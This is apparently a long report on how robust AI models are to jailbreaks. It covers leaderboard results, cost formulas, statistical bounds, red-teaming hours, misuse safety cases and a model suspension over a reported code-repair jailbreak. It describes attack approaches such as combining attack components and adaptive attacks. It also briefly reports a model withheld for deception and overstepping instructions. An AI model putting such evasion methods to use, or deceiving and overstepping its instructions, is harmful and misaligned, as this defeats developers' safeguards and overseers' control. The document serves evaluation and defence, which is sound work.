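Testers also found no universal jailbreaks for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's good results aren't limited to one release each.

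Skill made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that expertise helped more with exploiting known weak points than with finding new ones.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that both companies filter biology requests before the model answers. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, these filters blocked more than 80% of the biology requests but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks.

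The two strong models seem to have reached zero in different ways. Anthropic's system blocked every plain harmful request to Fable 5 before the model answered. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but less than 3% of the chemical ones, so the model had to refuse the rest itself. Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin in July probably helped. The leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so a system that blocked everything would get a perfect result.

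Grok 4.5 sometimes gave real help without a jailbreak. When the researchers repeated each of the 360 plain requests ten times, it gave real help at least once on 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on one request, and Fable 5 did so on none.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

The averages of $58 and $278 are the amounts spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 attacking Grok 4.5 and $5,000 attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone.

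An attacker needs just one universal jailbreak, however, and many of the 63 found on Grok may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding the first one. Their imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. That is enough to reliably distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. With simplified symbols, the expected cost is

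$$C=c\times\left[8+s\,(103-8)\right]\times\frac{N}{W}\times R$$

Here c is the average price of one request and s is the share of candidates that survive the first check. N is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both checks, so an attacker goes through N/W candidates on average to find one that passes both. R corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and higher if they are variations on one idea, because an attacker would take longer to come across that idea.

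Suppose a request costs two cents, 10% of candidates pass the first check, one in 50 passes both, and R is 2. On average, the attacker tries 50 candidates and sends 17.5 requests for each, which costs $17.50. The correction doubles this to $35.

With FAR.AI's data, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the first check would make the search roughly five to eleven times as expensive. The order of the models never changed when the researchers varied the formula's settings. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four in which Grok broke. These figures are good evidence that Grok is easier to jailbreak than Gemini, but they don't show which of Grok's domains is weakest.

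If no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, the researchers set W to about 3, the highest expected number of successes compatible with seeing none at 95% confidence. This produces the leaderboard's figure of more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok and Gemini have the same figure in biology, because it depends on how much FAR.AI searched, not on how strong each safeguard is. Timm and colleagues describe this figure as the least an attacker would have to spend, but the formula estimates an average, so a lucky attacker could spend much less.

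### Answers the grader missed

Timm and colleagues checked the automatic grader against people's judgements of 600 answers. The grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes (58 of 246).

The grader's missed successes matter a lot because an attack has to score 75% to pass. An attack that got real help with every request would score only about 76% on average, and one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fail. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes, even an attack that worked every time would average about 67%. The true miss rate must vary between attacks, since ten of the expert's attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, an older model. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it appears.

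The grader's miss rate is based entirely on successful jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini. People also reviewed 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and an older Claude model and found no successful jailbreaks. That is reassuring about those two models, but it is still unknown how reliably the grader would catch a rare success from Claude or GPT.

### Google's reply and the Minimal Standard

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He's right, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, as disguises did with Claude Opus 4, although Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. But severity can't explain why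 the same attacks worked hundreds of times on one model and never on another.

The test also leaves out some of the attacks that developers worry about most. Every attack was fixed in advance and sent as an ordinary chat message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, so none adapted to the model's responses. None gave the model tools or a long task to carry out as an agent. Adaptive attacks take more effort per attempt, but they can do better against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

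Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of these fixed attacks should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers could meet the standard with methods their competitors already use, such as checking requests and answers, monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and testing attacks in combination instead of one at a time.

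The standard is most useful for identifying bad safeguards. A model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks assembled mostly from public material. Other companies already stop these attacks, so the developer can't blame the state of the technology. But a more sophisticated attacker may still easily break a model that passes, as FAR.AI stresses.

Weak safeguards on one model also reduce the value of strong safeguards on others. In July, an attacker with no preference among the four models needed only enough effort to break Grok's safeguards. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore protect the public mainly from the things Fable 5 can do and Grok can't.

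### What zero failures prove

Suppose that a share p of all possible attacks would work. If a tester draws n attacks at random, the chance that none of them works is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with seeing no successes, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 attacks, p is about 0.3%. If more than 0.3% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks, a test of this size would have a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one.

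A rate below 0.3% can still be far too high. If the true rate were 0.2%, FAR.AI would have had about a 14% chance of finding nothing, so its result is compatible with that rate. At the same rate, anyone who then tried another 1,000 random attacks would have about an 86% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. There are over 100 million combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would mean at least 300,000 working jailbreaks.

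The bound also assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak it encounters. If it detects only 60% of them, because the grader makes mistakes and the three stages filter some out, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

A tighter bound requires a proportionally larger test. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random attacks, all of them failing, and one in a million would take about three million. Automation makes the first test feasible for a developer, and perhaps the second. Either would be an improvement, but would provide evidence only about attacks drawn at random from the same pool.

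For Fable 5, the leaderboard supports a narrow guarantee. Someone who randomly combines FAR.AI's 67 components would need, on average, at least about 330 attempts to find a jailbreak that works on three quarters of the requests in a domain. However, few serious attackers would search at random.

### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it ignores what an attacker learns from earlier ones. A thief trying every combination on a lock with three dials of ten numbers each may need 1,000 attempts. If each dial clicks at the right number, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 30. A safeguard can give attackers similar feedback when it blocks one wording and lets a slightly different one through.

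In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. So a zero on the leaderboard doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists for such a system. In November the institute published a case study on monitors, which are systems that watch what AI models do. It found that the choice of attack can make a test of a monitor misleading.

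Good red-teamers adapt too. They follow up on promising failures, abandon lines of attack that go nowhere and stop when they've seen enough. But ordinary statistical methods are valid only if the tester fixes the sampling method and the number of tests in advance. A tester who checks the results after every attempt and stops as soon as they look significant will eventually "find" a weakness even in a sound system.

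Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a way around this. Their statistics are anytime-valid, meaning that they stay correct whenever the tester stops and however the tester picks the next case. The method works like a series of bets against the developer's claim:

1. The developer claims that the system performs well enough on every group of requests above a certain size. In a safeguard test, the claim might be that it blocks at least 99% of the harmful requests in each group.
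2. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1, picks a group that looks weak, and bets that the system blocks only 90% of it.
3. Each blocked request multiplies the auditor's money by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Each request that gets through multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10.
4. The auditor can switch to another group, continue or stop at any time.

If the developer's claim is true, no way of choosing requests can be expected to make money. The chance that the auditor's money E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α:

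$$P\left(E_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

With α at 5%, the auditor can reject the claim once they have $20. If two of the first 18 requests get through, the auditor has about $22 and can stop. Zhou and colleagues report that their procedures sometimes reached a rigorous conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

Proving that a system is robust this way is much harder. Zhou and colleagues include a second series of bets, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a weak group. If those bets succeed, the system has passed that particular audit. To conclude that the whole system is robust, the auditor also needs a strategy that is certain to find a weak group eventually if one exists.

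No such strategy is known for jailbreaks. The method also ignores groups below the chosen size, so it may miss an unusual jailbreak that belongs to a tiny group. Anytime-valid statistics would help an auditor prove a weakness quickly and honestly, for example when expert graders are expensive. They would add much less to a result like Fable 5's, in which no attack succeeded.

### Hours of expert work

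AISI often measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The advantage of this method is that the experts can adapt as freely as an attacker. For certain kinds of request, AISI found that one model took 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. Davies, of its red team, described this as a rise from ten minutes to seven hours. The team still broke every system it tested.

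The improvement is large, but seven hours is less than a working day. Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The longer time for biological misuse fits FAR.AI's finding that Grok and Gemini held up best in biology, where developers have concentrated their safeguards.

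More capable models aren't automatically safer. In AISI's data, capability test scores explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards. The leaderboard is consistent with this, since four companies at or near the frontier got very different results against attacks that anyone could assemble.

Expert hours are also an imperfect measure, because the time depends on who the experts are, what tools they have and whether they've attacked a similar system before. A team that has learned how to break one developer's classifiers may break the next version faster even if it is stronger. The team may also take longer to break a version that is no stronger against other attacks, if the developer has fixed exactly the weaknesses the team knows how to find.

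An estimate of the time needed to break a safeguard is also imprecise when it is based on very few breaks. If a team finds one universal jailbreak after seven hours, and breaks occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average time to a break runs from about two hours to about 280. If the only evidence on two models were one break after ten minutes on the first and one after seven hours on the second, it would be barely enough to show that the second was harder to break. Several teams working separately would give a much better estimate, but skilled red-teamers are scarce and testing a good safeguard takes a lot of their time.

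### Breaks per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from public competitions, where people try to break anonymous models for prizes. For 54 models, the company has published the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the results for three models from November 2026. It also shows how many attempts an attacker would need for at least an even chance of one success if attempts were independent.

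| Model | Chemical: breaks per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological: breaks per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

These rates are much less reassuring than FAR.AI's zeros for older OpenAI models, but the two tests count different things. A single break is far easier to find than a jailbreak that works on 54 of 72 requests. Someone planning a complicated project would need many breaks or one universal jailbreak, while a single answer might be enough for someone stuck on one step.

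An average over attackers can be very misleading. In the latest competition, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts, according to Gray Swan. The rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything, even though the average contestant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, a contestant who sent just 200 would almost certainly get at least one break.

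Many contestants probably gave up after a few messages, which would explain part of this. But the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, so a small group likely had far better methods than the rest. A guarantee based on the 2.8% average would overstate the danger from most people and badly understate the danger from the best attackers. Developers would learn more from the break rate of the top 1% of contestants, or from how long the first break took.

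### Counting harmless requests

A developer can improve its result on all the measures above by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, launched a Safety Index in December 2026 that is meant to correct for this. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

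Suppose a score gives an invented weight of two thirds to refusing harmful requests and one third to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones would score 86. A model that does both correctly 95% of the time would score 95. The second is probably the better choice for a company that wants a useful assistant, but if the harmful requests were about building a biological weapon, it would let through five times as many of them.

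The index has five parts, one of which tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, including self-harm, child abuse, weapons and cyberattacks. This avoids arguments about what a model should refuse, but leaves out most of the dual-use requests that are hardest for safeguards to classify.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models itself without added classifiers, as an attacker would. But its index, like OpenAI's 91.5% figure for Astra, is based on a fixed set of requests, so it is more useful for choosing a product than for guaranteeing that safeguards will resist attackers.

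### Testing safeguards without warning the developer

FAR.AI's cost formula covers the price of requests but not the accounts an attacker might lose. At the 0.3% bound for Fable 5, a random search takes about 330 candidates on average. Trying each on eight requests means sending more than 2,600 plainly hostile messages. If the developer monitored accounts and banned each one after 20 of these messages, the attacker would go through more than 130 accounts, which could be a bigger obstacle than the $14,200.

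Testers can find out which is closer to the truth only by attacking from ordinary accounts without telling the developer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tried covert testing on a very small scale. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the office ran four tests in two scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots refused at first, then gave the testers information that the office judged viable for planning attacks.

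Four tests are too few to rank the models or estimate a success rate. But they are a reason not to read too much into FAR.AI's results, because the four tests included products from the two companies whose models held up in July. A larger covert study could record how many accounts each tester lost and how much help the tester got before losing them.

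## From test results to a claim about risk

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may give plenty of protection or far too little, depending on how many people would try, how long they would persist, and what they could do with the answers. A safety case is supposed to connect these facts to a decision about release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

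*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the whole argument has to rest on the safeguards.

### The claim and its supports

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, raises expected large-scale harm by no more than a threshold T. The developer can measure harm in deaths or dollars per year. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, so a one in 100 chance of losing $1 billion counts as $10 million. To choose T, the developer puts numbers on the risk levels in its rulebook. The aim is for the safeguarded model to pose about as much risk as a weaker model with no safeguards.

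Three claims support the top one:

1. The assistant can push risk past T in only one way, by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
2. Risk on that path stays below T while the safeguards work and the developer follows its own procedures.
3. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is on offer.

Nearly all the testing concerns the second claim, but the third can also fail. For months, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms. A safety case that assumed the classifiers covered every user would have been wrong during that time, however well they did in tests.

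### From a red team's hours to a curve

Experts on the threat first write a list of harmful requests that represent what a person on the chosen path would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get a system with nearly the same safeguards as the real one to answer them. They can reword the requests, split them up and take them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

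Account bans would spoil this test, because a banned red-teamer stops producing results. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test nobody loses an account, but the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost one and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity. If a red-teamer spends 40 hours on a set of requests and would have been banned five times, and a new account takes six hours to get, the developer records 70 hours.

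Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them past the end of the test, because some attackers will keep trying for longer than any red team has.

### The uplift model

The curve gives the cost of evading the safeguards. To turn this into expected harm, Clymer and colleagues add estimates of what attackers could achieve and how long they would be willing to work. With slightly simplified symbols, the harm added by the assistant is

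$$U=aD\int_0^\infty\left[p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\right]f(t)\,dt$$

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) is the distribution of attempts by the time t that people put into them. An attempt of length t succeeds with probability p_none(t) without the assistant and p_post(t) with the safeguarded assistant.

Nobody can observe p_post directly, so the developer starts from p_pre, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and slows the attacker down:

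$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker with an unprotected assistant makes Q useful requests per day, so r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker also needs E(r) days to evade them, which the developer reads off the red team's curve. The attacker therefore takes longer to make the same progress, and some people will give up before reaching that point.

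The formula assumes that attackers keep using the assistant even when the safeguards waste most of their time, so it can put their chance of success below what it would be with no AI at all. Real attackers would stop using the assistant, so a developer should use the higher of the two chances.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. Sixty give up after one month, 30 after three months and 10 after a year. T is $100 million a year.

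Without AI, nobody can succeed in the first two months, and each further month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. With unprotected AI, the chance starts to rise after two weeks and grows by 0.4 percentage points a month. The red team finds that each month of help takes two extra months of evasion. Someone who persists for three months therefore gets one month of help, and someone who persists for a year gets four.

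| | Chance after 1 month (60 people) | After 3 months (30 people) | After 12 months (10 people) | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.13 |
| Unprotected AI | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.88 |
| Safeguarded AI | 0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.20 |

Unprotected AI adds 0.75 successes a year, or $750 million in expected harm. Safeguarded AI adds 0.07, or $70 million, which is under the threshold.

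This result depends heavily on how the developer extended the curve. The example assumes that evasion stays equally hard all year. It could instead take two months to find a universal jailbreak that then keeps working. People who persist for three months would still get one month of help, but those who persist for a year would get ten months, and their chance of success would rise from 1.4% to 3.8%. Expected successes would then come to 0.44 a year, and the added harm would be $310 million, more than three times the threshold.

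Both versions give the same total after three months, so a developer who looks only at how many requests the red team had fulfilled by then would miss the difference. The shape of the curve matters as much as its end point. Fast patching can make attackers start searching for jailbreaks again. In the example safety case, the developer updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered ones.

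### How long a fix may take

An estimate made before release can suddenly become wrong if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep red-teaming after release and correct the deployment within one month if risk is on course to exceed T. If no fix works, the developer restricts access to the model.

One month is short enough only if risk stays below T in the meantime. If the safeguards fail at time t₀, the developer takes d days to notice and w days to fix them, and R is the yearly rate of added harm, the condition is

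$$R(t_0+s)\le T\quad\text{for every } s \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } d+w$$

After safeguards fail, risk may take a while to rise because attackers still have to do the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure in which people partway through an attempt kept their progress. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough.

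Other settings give a much worse result. In the worked example above, about a dozen of the people active at any moment would already be far enough along that unrestricted help would immediately raise their chances. The added harm would jump from a rate of $70 million a year to about $470 million on the first day. That developer would pass the test for normal operation but fail this one.

The month is a placeholder, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question. A month might suit a biological project that takes most of a year, but it is far too long for a cyberattack that takes about three hours, like the one by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. For such threats, a developer would have to show that the safeguards will hardly ever fail, since it can't count on repairing them in time.

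### Red-teamers in place of attackers

Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on red-teamers being at least as good at evading safeguards as the people they represent. The developer therefore hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them more the more their attacks raise its risk estimate, drops the weakest performers and gives none of them shares in the company. They may use anything an attacker could, including a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. Apart from its normal patching, the developer doesn't train its safeguards against the red team's attacks, because the system might then resist the red team better than it resists other attackers.

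These rules are sensible, but they compare the average red-teamer with the average novice. A few attackers may be much better than average, and in Gray Swan's November competition a quarter of the contestants achieved all the breaks. A novice without this skill can also use a jailbreak passed on by a skilled friend. A red team that watches forums and black markets will find jailbreaks that people post or sell, but not those a small group keeps to itself.

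### Attackers who aren't novices

In this safety case, a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The first supporting claim is that only novices need to be considered, because the assistant could not help anyone else enough to push risk past T. The evidence for this claim is an expert interpretation of the model's capability test results.

For biology, that claim has some support in Anthropic's tentative judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts needed to make a novel weapon. But a trained microbiologist who wants to make a known weapon needs less help than a novice and knows which questions to ask. If 20 answers are enough, the time spent evading safeguards barely slows the project. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

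The focus on novices looks wrong for cyberattacks. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign already knew how to attack a network and used Claude to do it faster and on a larger scale. A developer would need a separate safety case for such attackers, with a more skilled red team and different estimates of what the attackers could do without the model.

### Inputs that experts have to guess

The red team measures only one of the risk model's main inputs. Capability tests help estimate another, the chance that an attempt succeeds with unprotected AI. Experts have to estimate the rest, because mass-casualty attacks are rare and nobody can survey the people planning them. These inputs include how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do.

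Moderate errors can reverse the decision. In the worked example, if ten of the 60 people who give up after a month persisted for a year instead, the added harm would rise from $70 million to $110 million, which is over the threshold.

The usual remedy is to make every guess pessimistic, but the safety margins multiply. If an expert doubles both the number of attempts and the damage to be safe, the estimate quadruples to $280 million, and the developer would have to hold back a model even though its best estimate of the risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues warn about false alarms of this kind. They call their own formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They're probably right, mainly because the formula shows which guess a decision depends on, but the dollar figure deserves much less trust.

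### When an open model changes the baseline

The uplift model compares a world with the assistant to one without it. If attackers can download a capable open-weight model, the world without the assistant is already more dangerous than it would otherwise be.

Suppose an open model in the worked example is half as useful as the unprotected assistant, so that it adds 0.2 points a month after the first two weeks. Together, attackers could expect 0.44 successes a year with the open model, compared with 0.20 with the safeguarded assistant, so they would choose the open model. The assistant then adds no harm and easily passes its safety case, but the public faces $440 million in expected harm a year, up from $130 million when there was no AI. The safety case is still correct about the assistant, but it is a much weaker guide to how safe the public is.

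Attackers can also combine the two models. If the open model can handle four out of five requests, they need to evade the assistant's safeguards only for the fifth. Each month of help would then take about 12 days of evasion instead of two months. If the combination works as well as the unprotected assistant, attackers can expect 0.57 successes a year. The assistant now adds 0.13 successes a year, or $130 million, to what the open model allows, so it fails even though its safeguards are as strong as when it passed.

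A developer should therefore redo the whole calculation when a much better open model appears. If the developer updates only the baseline, its own model will look safer than it is.

### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

Some developers might hope to lower their risk estimates because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. For example, disguised language made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate on science questions. An attacker who gets through the safeguards but receives worse advice is less likely to succeed.

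Anthropic tested this in May 2026 and found that the benefit mostly disappears as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and gave the models five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and counted the best result, as a sensible attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, with as much time to reason as it could use, lost 7.7%.

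The average also overstates how well the defender is protected, because attackers can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage to the model's answers. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the strongest automated attack in the study. On the three models that Anthropic protected with its biology classifiers, the same attack got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifiers more successfully did no more damage to the answers, so attackers don't have to accept worse answers in exchange for better evasion.

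Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability when they write safety cases for frontier models. In the worked example, if a developer assumes that jailbreaks cut the chance of success by a third, as they cut Haiku's accuracy, the added harm falls from $70 million to about $10 million. With the figure for Opus 4.6, it falls only to about $55 million. Test accuracy is a crude substitute for success in a real project, but the developer's error would still be large.

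Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. They lowered scores more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly tested memory. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals carried out a task as an agent, a smaller set of jailbreaks cut its performance by 40% on average. A loss of that size could slow an attacker who wants a model to run a whole project. But this is one early result on a model that Anthropic has since surpassed, and the trend across the five models gives little reason to expect the loss to last.

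### What developers have adopted

OpenAI's existing release rule is looser than the top claim of a safety case. The *Preparedness Framework* prohibits releasing a model with "High" capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. These people therefore decide case by case what counts as "sufficiently", which a numerical T would settle in advance.

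In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines mainly address models that misbehave during training, and they don't provide the argument linking harmful requests to expected harm that a misuse safety case needs.

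OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers misuse as well. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says asking for stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence in them.

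OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model proved more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions. The decision shows that the company will hold a model back, but because it concerned the model's own behaviour, it doesn't show how weak the evidence on misuse would have to be to stop a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

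### What outsiders can check

Outsiders see a lot of test data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed jailbreak prompts and on jailbreaks that take several messages. Results like these could support one step of a safety case. To check the other steps, a reader would need to know how long skilled people took to get past the complete system, how much bans delay them, how many attackers the company expects and how much risk it accepts.

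Some outside assessors now work inside OpenAI and can see more. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

Developers have good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret. A list of harmful requests written by weapons experts could be dangerous in itself, and a description of successful jailbreaks would help people repeat them. The red team's curves are much less sensitive. A developer could publish them along with the cost of a ban, its estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they persist, and the value of T. Anyone could then redo the calculation with different estimates and see, for example, whether the release was acceptable only because the developer assumed most attackers give up after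 a month.

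## Reporting, rating and fixing jailbreaks

Under Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a developer has one month to repair safeguards that have failed. This deadline helps only if somebody reports the failure, the developer agrees it is serious, and a fix exists. In June 2026, a report about Claude Fable 5 led to a worldwide suspension of the model, largely because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious it was.

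### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous and well-known jailbreaker, claimed almost immediately to have broken it. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals and that the separate classifiers still worked. It added that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

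The report that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the report and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts for testing the patches. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

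Amazon called government officials on Thursday evening. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

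The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

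Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the two sides said

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. By his account, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks also questioned how Anthropic could call the jailbreak minor after promoting Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation (New Kerala, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

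In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. When a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had at the time and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers didn't share its alarm about the safeguards, at least by the end of June.

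Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described it as a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. In later tests, the company found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also warned that if every frontier developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt.

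Moussouris went further and denied that any bypass had occurred. In her view, Fable 5 had found a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, which is what defenders most need from a model. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, according to an extract posted by Willison (2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Most of them hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much they valued the model than of what the researchers had found.

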